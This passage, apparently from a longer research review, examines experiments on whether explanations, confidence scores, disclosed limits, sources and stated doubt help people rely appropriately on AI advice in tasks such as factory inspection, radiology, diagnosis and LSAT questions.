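All of these participants were lay people, and most had no particular skill at the task. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) instead tested experts on work close to their own. Workers at a Siemens factory looked at 200 pictures of electronic products and marked each as faultless or defective. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked at 50 chest X-rays and decided whether each showed a lung lesion. Every participant saw the AI's score, from 0 to 100, for how likely a defect or lesion was. One condition showed only this score, and the other added a heatmap of which part of the picture the AI had relied on.

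The table gives the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on pictures with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on pictures without one, so participants can't score well by calling every picture faultless.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Rejected wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
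| Discrimination (points) | 79.9 | 95.5 | 30.1 | 32.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

(These figures cover all the pictures, including those on which the participant would have agreed with the AI anyway, so they are not comparable with discrimination among initial disagreements.)

In the factory experiment, workers with heatmaps followed more correct predictions and rejected more wrong ones than workers without them, as advocates of explanations had hoped. Of the workers with heatmaps, 73% did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. They took about five seconds a picture, no longer than the others. Everyone had a picture of a faultless product for reference, so a worker with a heatmap could check the highlighted spot to see whether a component was missing or damaged. The experiment involved one shift of workers, 48 people if each judged all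 200 pictures, and nobody knows how well the result would hold in other factories.

The radiologists' overall improvement looks similar but came about differently. Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help experts overrule wrong predictions, but with heatmaps the radiologists followed more wrong predictions as well as more right ones, and their discrimination hardly changed. They identified 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they had heatmaps, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. From the reported averages, these fell from about 32% of the clear X-rays to about 23%. That could spare patients unnecessary tests, but it doesn't show that radiologists became much better at telling when the AI was wrong.

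### Diagnosis, car prices and reasoning puzzles

A larger medical experiment, closer to the worked example at the start, found the same pattern. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each. For each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. The researchers randomly assigned students to see recommendations with or without clinical reasons. They measured accuracy as the share of points a student put on the right diagnosis, so 60 points scored 0.6.

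Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The paper gives three different sets of figures for these effects, which lead to different net gains if the AI is right 73.4% of the time, as the researchers found in pilot tests:

| Where the figures appear | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong | Net effect at 73.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
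| Abstract | +4.3 points | −4.6 points | +1.9 points |
| Text of the results | +6.0 points | −4.4 points | +3.2 points |
| Table of average accuracies | +6.3 points | −4.9 points | +3.3 points |

The paper reports a net gain of 3.2 points, which matches the text of its results. The abstract's figures give a net gain of only 1.9 points (0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6). The effects have the same direction in all three sets of figures, but quoting the abstract's 4.3 and 4.6 with the 3.2 combines inconsistent numbers.

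When students started with a wrong diagnosis and then saw right advice, they ended with the right diagnosis 74.6% of the time without an explanation and 88.4% of the time with one. When they started with the right diagnosis and then saw wrong advice, they kept their diagnosis 35.7% of the time without an explanation and 21.3% of the time with one. These averages are rough counterparts of RAIR and RSR, and treating them that way gives a discrimination of 0.10 both with and without explanations. The explanations made students more willing to take the AI's advice, to almost the same degree whether it was right or wrong.

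Wrong advice did most of its damage even without an explanation. Students who started with the right diagnosis had rated it about 80% likely before they saw the AI's recommendation. Wrong advice alone lowered this to 36%, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 14 points. Removing explanations from such a system would therefore leave most of the effect of wrong advice in place.

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students took the AI to be. A student who thinks all five diagnoses are equally likely starts by giving each 20%. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other diagnoses, the student should then give the diagnosis it recommends 73%. A student who gives it 88% is acting as if the AI were right 88% of the time. The calculation can be adjusted for students who start out favouring one diagnosis.

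| Accuracy implied by students' answers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| With explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

Students trusted the AI too much on this measure even without explanations, and explanations added 3 to 4 points in both columns. However, the benchmark assumes that the AI is equally reliable on every case. A student who recognised an easy case would be right to trust the AI more on it, so some of the excess trust when the AI was right may have been justified.

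The paper recommends giving explanations only when the AI is confident enough or the user is less skilled, and estimates that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than explaining everything. The estimate is calculated, because none of the four groups of students received explanations on that basis. Bansal and colleagues came closest to testing the recommendation when they varied explanations with the AI's confidence, which did not improve accuracy.

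The AI in the diagnosis experiment was right in nearly three cases out of four, but the one in an experiment on car prices was right only half the time. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (*Unveiling the hidden layer*) asked 200 people online to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Their classifier was 98% accurate, so they altered some of its inputs to produce enough errors. About half the participants saw which features of the car had pushed the AI's answer one way or the other, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. On average, each participant gave up a right answer for wrong advice 1.0 times and a wrong answer for right advice 0.6 times, so people would have done slightly better without the AI.

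Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have two opposing effects. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. People with those views accepted more wrong advice. When the analysis controlled for both views, people who found the AI more transparent accepted less wrong advice.

This may be how explanations mislead people, but the experiment can't establish it because the researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations. They measured trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the tasks, and people who had often followed the AI may have rated it more highly for that reason. The randomised comparison found only a weak correlation (0.105) between seeing explanations and accepting harmful advice. This accounts for about 1% of the variation and could easily be chance in a group of 200.

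In the experiments so far, people who saw more persuasive reasons at least changed their answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that explanations can change people's confidence but leave their accuracy about the same. In their first study, 27 master's students solved puzzles that asked for the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation from a language model, with a chance to revise each time.

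The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on accuracy. The students also read that the AI was about 76% accurate, but this figure combined 87.9% for one model with 62.5% for the other, so it matched neither model's accuracy.

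The second study gave 100 students harder puzzles of the same kind, on which the AI was right 60% of the time. Students working alone scored 24.6%, and every form of AI support raised this to between 53.5% and 60.5%. Explanations, heatmaps and probabilities for each option did not detectably improve on showing the AI's answer alone. Students with a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest share of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

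In the third study, which used LSAT questions, the language model's explanations helped a great deal. Eighty students, 20 in each condition, answered ten questions with an AI that was again right on 60% of them.

| What students saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
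| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this experiment, people got better both at using the AI's right answers and at correcting its wrong ones. Agreeing with the AI more often across the board can't produce that result, and the 72.5% accuracy is well above the AI's own 60%. This is the strongest result for explanations in any of these experiments outside the Siemens factory. But it rests on 20 people per condition and ten questions, and no group worked without the AI, so the groups may have differed in ability. The paper also gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes, which suggests a copying error in one of them. A larger replication would be more useful than further analysis of these 80 students.

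### Why the results conflict

The difference that best accounts for these results is whether the explanations of wrong answers looked wrong to the people reading them. This is the information condition again, and the design of some experiments made it almost impossible to meet. For their LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote an argument for each wrong option in the same tone and at about the same length as the arguments for right ones, which removed some of the clues a reader might have used. Khanna and colleagues say that their AI's explanations were about equally rich in content for right and wrong diagnoses, and their students' discrimination did not improve. In the factory, by contrast, a worker could compare the highlighted component with a picture of an intact one.

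The LSAT study by Cohen and colleagues fits this account if the language model's explanations of its wrong answers contained faulty steps that students could spot. This is plausible because the model was explaining answers it had produced itself, while the expert explanations came from the earlier experiment, in which people wrote an argument for every answer option. But nobody measured how convincing either kind of explanation was when the answer was wrong, and the result may instead reflect the language model's explanations being longer or clearer.

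The users' own knowledge matters too, though less consistently. Wang and Yin's results on two tasks suggest this, and the factory workers could already reject 86% of wrong predictions without heatmaps, compared with 58% for the radiologists. People who can nearly solve a task themselves may only need to be shown where to look. The students who gained most on the LSAT weren't experts, and professional expertise alone is clearly not enough, since the radiologists rejected fewer wrong predictions when they had heatmaps.

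Making people answer first explains the conflict even less reliably. Answering first seems to have protected people from the apartment formula, but the medical students also committed to a first diagnosis, and wrong advice still moved them a long way. The comparison group doesn't explain the conflict either. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a display that already included the AI's confidence, which is harder to beat than an answer alone. But the factory workers without heatmaps also saw a score, and they still did much worse than those with heatmaps.

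The AI's accuracy accounts for many of the differences in overall scores but not for differences in discrimination. If explanations raise accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI is right and lower it by 4.9 when it is wrong, as in the table of medical students' accuracies, they raise the average whenever the AI is right more than 44% of the time. Nearly any AI that a hospital would consider buying is right more often than that, so explanations with these effects would raise average accuracy even if they never helped a doctor recognise a mistake.

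These experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them can only suggest causes. A better test would keep the task, the users and the AI the same and vary only how easily users can check the explanation. At the factory, for example, researchers could give all the workers heatmaps but take the reference picture away from half of them. If the workers without the picture followed more wrong predictions, that would be good evidence that heatmaps help by making the answer easier to check.

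## Experiments on confidence scores and disclosed limits

Confidence scores and disclosed limits show the user how often or where a system fails, but not the reasons for its outputs. The radiologist needs medical knowledge to judge whether the red patch is in a sensible place, but not to read a confidence score of 80%.

Lay people often ask for this kind of information. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, reports that participants who wanted to calibrate their trust asked for performance figures first and for the features behind the AI's output second. Some also asked how much data the AI had learned from, and one reasoned that a larger database gives the AI more experience. These requests show what people think would help them, but the information may not actually help.

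### What a calibrated score is worth

Suppose an AI answers 300 questions, of which 100 are easy for it, 100 moderate and 100 hard. The user alone would be right 70% of the time in each group. The user believes the AI's confidence scores, so they follow the AI whenever its score is above 70%.

| Questions | AI right | Calibrated score | User's right answers | Overconfident score | User's right answers |
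|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 95 | 95%, so follows | 95 | 99%, so follows | 95 |
| 100 moderate | 75 | 75%, so follows | 75 | 90%, so follows | 75 |
| 100 hard | 55 | 55%, so decides alone | 70 | 80%, so follows | 55 |
| Total | 225 | | 240 | | 225 |

With calibrated scores, the user gets 15 more answers right than the AI would alone. That gain disappears when the scores are overconfident, because the user then follows the AI on everything. The overconfident scores still correctly rank the questions by how likely the AI is to be right, so a user who learned from experience that the AI is right only 55% of the time when it reports 80% could get those 15 answers back. Many users, however, never get the feedback they would need to learn this.

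The example also assumes that the questions that are hard for the AI are no harder than the others for the user. If the user were right on 85% of the easy questions, 70% of the moderate ones and 55% of the hard ones, the average would still be 70%, but the AI would be at least as good in every group. The user could then do no better than follow the AI on every question, so even a perfectly calibrated score would not add any right answers.

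### Scores beside single predictions

Something like this probably happened in the income-prediction experiment. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether people from the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each fact was the proportion of people sharing it who earned that much, to give the workers something like an expert's background knowledge. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

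After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw information from the AI, chose whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's, and then learned the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues drew eight cases from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so the workers saw many more uncertain cases than they would have in a random sample.

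Half the workers saw the AI's confidence, worded as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures closely matched how often the AI was right. Some workers saw the AI's prediction, while others had to decide whether to delegate without seeing it. Finally, half the workers used a model that they knew lacked marital status, the most informative of the eight facts.

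Showing workers the AI's confidence scores brought their reliance on it into line with its confidence. Workers who saw no scores relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. Those who saw scores relied on it considerably more when its confidence was above 80% and apparently slightly less when it was below 60%. This was true even when they couldn't see the AI's prediction.

But the final predictions were not detectably more accurate. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate in every confidence band. With only two possible answers, exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so the more accurate side is right in most of them. The average worker would therefore have done best by following the AI even when its confidence was barely above 50%. When the AI was very confident, workers usually agreed with it already, so relying on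 it more changed few answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores would improve decisions if people had information that the model lacked. Half of their workers did have one such piece of information, marital status, and the scores didn't detectably improve their accuracy either. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it appears, because marital status can't have helped people correct the model much. Leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary test data only from 84% to 83%. The beer reviews used by Bansal and colleagues gave people more opportunity to correct the AI, because the AI was less accurate than the average person on the reviews where its confidence was lower. In that task, people with confidence scores did better than either people or the AI alone.

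In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence scores with explanations. Nine new workers saw a bar chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers compared them with nine workers from the first experiment who had seen scores and nine who had seen neither scores nor explanations. Only the workers with scores relied on the AI more when it was more confident. Accuracy did not detectably differ among the three groups.

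The workers could in principle have inferred the AI's confidence from the chart, because the bars nearly cancel out when the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people just checked whether the longest bars made sense. Being married is a plausible reason to predict a high income, and the chart often showed that reason whether or not the AI was confident. So the explanation looked much the same even when the AI was likely to be wrong, which is the problem the information condition describes. Each group had only nine people, and the explanation group was recruited separately, so the experiment is only weak evidence that scores work better than charts of this kind.

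### Telling users about limits

A developer can also describe a system's limits once, before anyone uses it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this in a study with 418 people in Britain, after registering their hypotheses in advance. Each participant looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, together with an AI's assessment of whether each was a melanoma. The display always included a melanoma score, a heatmap and a "reliability" score for how familiar the picture was to the AI. What varied was the introduction, in which participants saw one of the following:

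- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two examples in which it was not confident
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture can greatly change the AI's prediction even though the lesion is the same

Participants rated each prediction from 0 to 100 for how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was, but made no diagnoses themselves. The 10% of participants who best estimated the accuracy earned an extra £1.50, so nobody gained by just reporting high or low trust. The ratings of trust and trustworthiness were so closely correlated (0.93) that the researchers combined them.

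Ventura and colleagues defined calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the AI's measured performance. They used six benchmarks, including the AI's accuracy on the 15 cases the participant saw. In this analysis they averaged each person's ratings, so someone who rated every prediction 70 would count as well calibrated if the AI was right about 70% of the time, even though they had shown no ability to tell good predictions from bad ones.

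Average trust was 73 among people who saw the AI's weakness demonstrated and 67 among those who saw no examples, so the demonstration did not make people more cautious. The two groups differed in how well calibrated their trust was on only three of the six benchmarks, and on four for estimated accuracy. The paper's abstract describes the effect as reliable, but its discussion describes the differences as inconsistent, which fits these results better.

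It is also doubtful that the demonstration caused the difference, because the people who saw it had also seen two examples. Their ratings did not detectably differ from those of participants who saw the same two examples without the demonstration. Perhaps the warning was hard to use. A photographer can see snow, but someone looking at a picture of a mole can't see whether a slight rotation would have changed the AI's prediction.

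Ventura and colleagues conclude that which cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, while the introduction added about 3%. But the AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the distance between ratings and performance would have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings. The set accounted for only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

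The researchers had also expected calibration to improve with practice. They found no sign of this, although they couldn't fit a reliable model of how calibration changed over the 15 cases. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

Admitting a more specific weakness may work better. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to estimate the calories in dishes from pictures. For each dish, participants chose whether to rely on themselves or on an AI agent. The agent's explanations stressed honesty about its abilities and confidence, transparency about how it reached its estimate, or fairness, which meant being open about risks such as biases in its data. The honesty explanations resembled a confidence score, the transparency explanations resembled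 an ordinary explanation, and the fairness explanations resembled a disclosed limit.

*Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, 2024) formally sets out the study's definition of appropriate trust, which combines three facts: who the person believes is better at the task, who is actually better, and whom the person chooses. Trust is appropriate when all three match. A person who wrongly believes the agent is better and chooses it has over-trusted it, and one who wrongly believes they are better themselves and decides alone has under-trusted it. Someone who believes the agent is better but decides alone is inconsistent, even if they turn out to be right. Measures based only on behaviour can't detect this inconsistency.

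Participants showed appropriate trust more often when the agent was open about possible biases than when it gave either of the other explanations. But their reported trust grew and recovered best when the agent was honest about its abilities. A count of appropriate choices can't show whether openness about bias helped people recognise the dishes that the agent would misjudge, or made them warier in general, which would also have helped in this task.

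### Choosing between systems

Sometimes users have to choose an AI system before they can find out how good it is. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation with 330 people. Each person made 30 decisions, ten on each of three questions: whether skin lesions were malignant, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems without seeing its answer first. A right answer earned 30 coins.

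Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, but a third of the bad systems had a high accuracy label because they had done well in tests and then failed on the participants' cases. All participants learned after each decision whether it was right, but the systems were then replaced with a new set, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

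In the table, the second and third columns follow from the experiment's design. The fourth combines participants with and without labels.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a right answer, system picked at random | Chance, system picked from those labelled accurate | Decisions delegated | Coins gained from labels per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 |
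| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8 (could be chance) |

The labels did not detectably change how often people delegated, but they helped people avoid bad systems. When three or six of the systems were bad, this gave people about one more right answer in every ten decisions. When nine were bad, even a system with a high accuracy label was usually a poor choice. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so most participants in that group should have delegated nothing, yet they delegated a third of their decisions.

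Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw the quality of each system's data, which identified the good one with certainty. They earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than people without any information, or about three more right answers, but delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues estimate that they earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust could each explain why they didn't delegate more, but the experiment doesn't show which did.

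Labels would probably help less in a real market. A system that is right 15% of the time on a task with two possible answers does far worse than chance, and few companies could keep selling such a system.

### When disclosure works better than explanation

Only the second experiment by Zhang and colleagues directly compared scores with explanations, and it had nine participants per group, so any general judgment rests partly on theory. A score should be more useful than an explanation when the user can't tell a good reason from a bad one or has no time to check. For the score to help, the user must also be better than the AI on some of the cases where the AI is unsure, which was not true of the income predictions.

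Even a perfectly calibrated score can't always show which answers are wrong. In the example of 300 questions, the AI gets 25 of the 100 moderate ones wrong, but all 100 have the same score of 75%. An explanation could expose those 25 mistakes if the user were able to check it. This is probably why the Siemens factory workers improved so much with heatmaps even though they already had a score. A lay person using a skin-lesion app can't check a heatmap in this way and would probably benefit more from a calibrated score.

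Erlei and colleagues found that accuracy labels help users choose a system. However, these labels can't show which of the system's outputs are wrong. General warnings seem to be the least useful form of disclosure unless they describe failures that users can recognise, as the warning about the apartment's unusual combination of rooms did.

### Calibration depends on right answers

All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, which a developer can only establish with verified answers. The developer groups past outputs by score and counts how many in each group were right. If only 62 of 100 outputs marked 80% were right, the system is overconfident and should mark such outputs 62%. Zhang and colleagues name two standard methods for this correction, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which both use labelled data to convert a model's raw scores into realistic probabilities. Zhang's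 team could check their own model because the census had recorded what people earned.

The number of verified answers matters too. With 100 at a given score, a true accuracy of 80% could easily be measured as anything from 72% to 88%. Narrowing the range to within two points of the true accuracy takes about 1,500 verified answers at that score alone. The answers also have to come from the kind of cases users will bring. Otherwise, the scores may have the same problem as the accuracy labels on the bad systems that had tested well.

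The reliability score in the skin-lesion study has the same problem. The AI can calculate it for a new picture without knowing the diagnosis, but a reliability of 11 does not mean that the prediction has an 11% chance of being right. To find out how much more often the AI errs at 11 than at 90, someone has to compare its predictions with verified diagnoses. Researchers also need the correct answers to find out how often a language model is right when it expresses doubt with words such as "probably."

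## Experiments on language models' explanations, sources and stated doubt

Suppose the hospital replaces the radiologist's program with a language model, a system trained to produce text. It writes her a page about the mammogram that describes a mass, compares it with last year's scan, names a diagnosis and recommends a biopsy, with reasons throughout. The model could have written equally fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis, and the reasons it gives may not describe how it reached its answer. She also has several things to judge instead of one, and might believe the description of the mass, doubt the comparison and ignore the recommendation.

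Most experiments avoid this last complication by using questions with one right answer and showing everyone a fixed response. Researchers can then record who followed the AI and whether it was right, but these experiments leave out open-ended requests, which may have no right answer.

### Stated reasons and the actual process

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean the reasons a language model gives for why its answer is correct, which may not be the reasons it produced that answer. One of the study's questions was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI answered no, because Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48%. A reader can settle the question by looking up those figures, but they don't show whether the model used them to reach its answer.

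*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, distinguishes three easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the model's underlying computation, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them achieve their goals. The Brazil explanation is plausible and useful whether or not it is faithful.

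In some experiments, the explanation can't be a record of how the model chose its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the option a model gave the highest probability on a multiple-choice question, then prompted the model again to explain that option. The model had to justify an answer that was already fixed, whether or not it was correct.

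This may not matter for a single decision, as Fok and Weld argued about the line through the maze. It matters more when people use an explanation to predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model rejects a loan application mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but gives low income as the reason. The loan officer checks the income, finds that it is low and accepts the decision. Her check can't reveal that the postcode mattered more, so she will wrongly expect the model to approve a richer applicant from the same street.

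### Fluent reasons

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, each with a response from "Theta", an invented AI. The researchers prepared the responses with ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity, a search tool built on language models. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, so that participants would need help. For each person, Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. In each set of four, one response had an explanation, one had links to sources, one had both and one had neither. Participants did not learn which answers were right.

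Explanations made people agree with Theta more often when it was right and also when it was wrong, the same pattern as in most experiments with older systems. (Participants saw Theta's response from the start, so the experiment could measure only agreement.)

Explanations that contradicted themselves were an exception. In an earlier part of the research, ChatGPT told a participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted twice. When Theta's explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself in this way, people agreed with the answer less often than when the explanation was consistent or when there was none. This fits the information condition, since anyone who read carefully could see the mistake. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers used them as they occurred instead of adding them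 at random, so something else about those three questions could have made people suspicious.

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge whether a model's answers are right from its ordinary explanations. They asked 122 people to read the explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from its internal probabilities and did not show to participants. They scored both by how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

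| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People reading its explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

So the models contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers received hardly any of it. People also overestimated the accuracy of the two models that answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and as a result the three models answered only 55%, 50% and 63% correctly. The overestimate would probably have been smaller on typical questions.

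In a second experiment, with 179 people, longer explanations from GPT-3.5 made people more confident in its answers but didn't make them better at discriminating between right and wrong ones. A long explanation was typically 115 words and a short one 34, while some responses gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

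The participants were not experts, though, and many of the questions were at university level. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A physicist reading an explanation of a physics problem might well do better.

Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes out before it answers, are longer still, so users have more to check and more chances to miss something. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people flawed traces and asked how much they agreed with the answer, how much they trusted the model and whether they noticed an error. Trust was more closely related to whether people agreed with the answer than to whether the reasoning was sound, and people who missed an error often reported high trust or agreement. Missing steps were particularly hard to notice, perhaps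 because readers fill them in without realising.

These are associations between people's answers to several questions, so they don't show which came first. People may have stopped looking for errors because they agreed with the answer, or kept trusting the model because they had seen nothing wrong. The experiment does suggest that showing a model's working is not enough to make people check it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares different ways of presenting a trace. It measures whether people can follow how the steps depend on each other and find the faulty one, and whether they prefer the formats that help them do so.

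### Expressing doubt

If a model's internal confidence is informative, putting it into words could help people judge its answers. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, responses began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident in the answers when the wording was more certain. The wording was unrelated to the model's confidence on that question, so it did not indicate whether the answer was right.

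To simulate a model that expressed its doubt honestly, the researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers than it had with ordinary explanations. But people answered the multiple-choice questions no more accurately, probably because, as with the income predictions, they had no better answer to give instead.

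Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tried three other ways to make people more careful. They recruited 400 people, who answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers controlled which advice people saw, so that half of it was wrong on the LSAT questions. One group saw an ordinary answer with an explanation. The other groups saw one of these changes:

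- a disclaimer at the end of every response, reminding them to verify the information
- red or pink shading on words that the model had been unsure about when it wrote them
- a response that argued for an answer without stating it, so that people had to work out which one it meant

The table covers the LSAT questions on which the participant and the AI initially disagreed.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
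|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Shaded words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

People followed wrong advice less often with each of the three changes. They also followed right advice less often with shading and with unstated answers, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer detectably improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, which is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice.

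It is odd that the disclaimer did best, because it was the same on every response and couldn't indicate which ones were wrong. It might have worked by prompting people to reread the argument, where some of them spotted a flaw. The result might also be luck. The researchers tested this ratio twelve times, once for each change on the LSAT and three times for each on the jars, and only the disclaimer's result on the LSAT passed the usual threshold (p = 0.04). About one in twenty such tests will pass by chance when there is no real effect. The result also rests on two LSAT questions, and final answers were not detectably more accurate with the disclaimer or either of the other changes. It would need to be repeated with more questions before it could justify redesigning a chatbot.

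The shading probably failed because it measured the probability of each word rather than of the claim. Bo and colleagues coloured a word red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was below about 61%. When "large" and "big" would both fit, a model may give each a low probability even if it gives the fact itself a high one. It may also give a high probability to every word of a false statement. Participants rated the advice with shading as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice.

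The jar task let the researchers measure partial reliance. Someone who first guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has moved halfway. If a move of more than half counts as following the advice, people given ordinary responses followed advice that would have improved their estimate 80% of the time and advice that wouldn't 61% of the time. When the researchers removed the last step of the calculation, so that people had to work out the AI's estimate themselves, both rates were 45%, apparently because people didn't think the sum was worth doing. None of the changes improved appropriate reliance on this task.

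Another problem with confidence scores is that, when more than one system gives them, the higher score may belong to a wrong answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI agents. On the questions that teams discussed, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An agent nicknamed RodeRunner used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. Its teammate Magicarp correctly answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence, so a team that chose the answer with the higher score would have lost the points.

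Confidence poorly predicted whether teams changed their answers. A researcher watched the recordings and noted what teams mentioned when they chose between conflicting answers. Those who went by confidence were right 52.3% of the time according to the main text and 54.5% according to the appendix, little better than a coin toss. However, the appendix's percentages imply only about 11 such choices, 6 of them right, which is too few to tell much about how good the scores were. Teams that went by the explanation were right in about 25 of 30 cases, a higher rate but also a small sample.

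### Sources and evidence

In the experiment with Theta, people who saw links to sources agreed with it more often when it was right, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. They also agreed with it less often when it was wrong, an effect explanations did not have.

It isn't obvious why the sources helped. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggest that the sources may have helped mainly by looking credible. But credible-looking sources should make people more willing to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. The fall in agreement with wrong answers more likely came from the minority who clicked, since Kim and colleagues had made sure that the linked pages contained correct information.

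The smaller study that preceded this experiment supports that reading. Sixteen people answered factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT-4o while thinking aloud. When its first answer was wrong, they ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases, about as confidently as when they agreed with a right one. Over the whole study, participants reached the right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on a Go board, then looked at the sources and found that ChatGPT had the board size wrong. In 4 of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still went along with a wrong answer.

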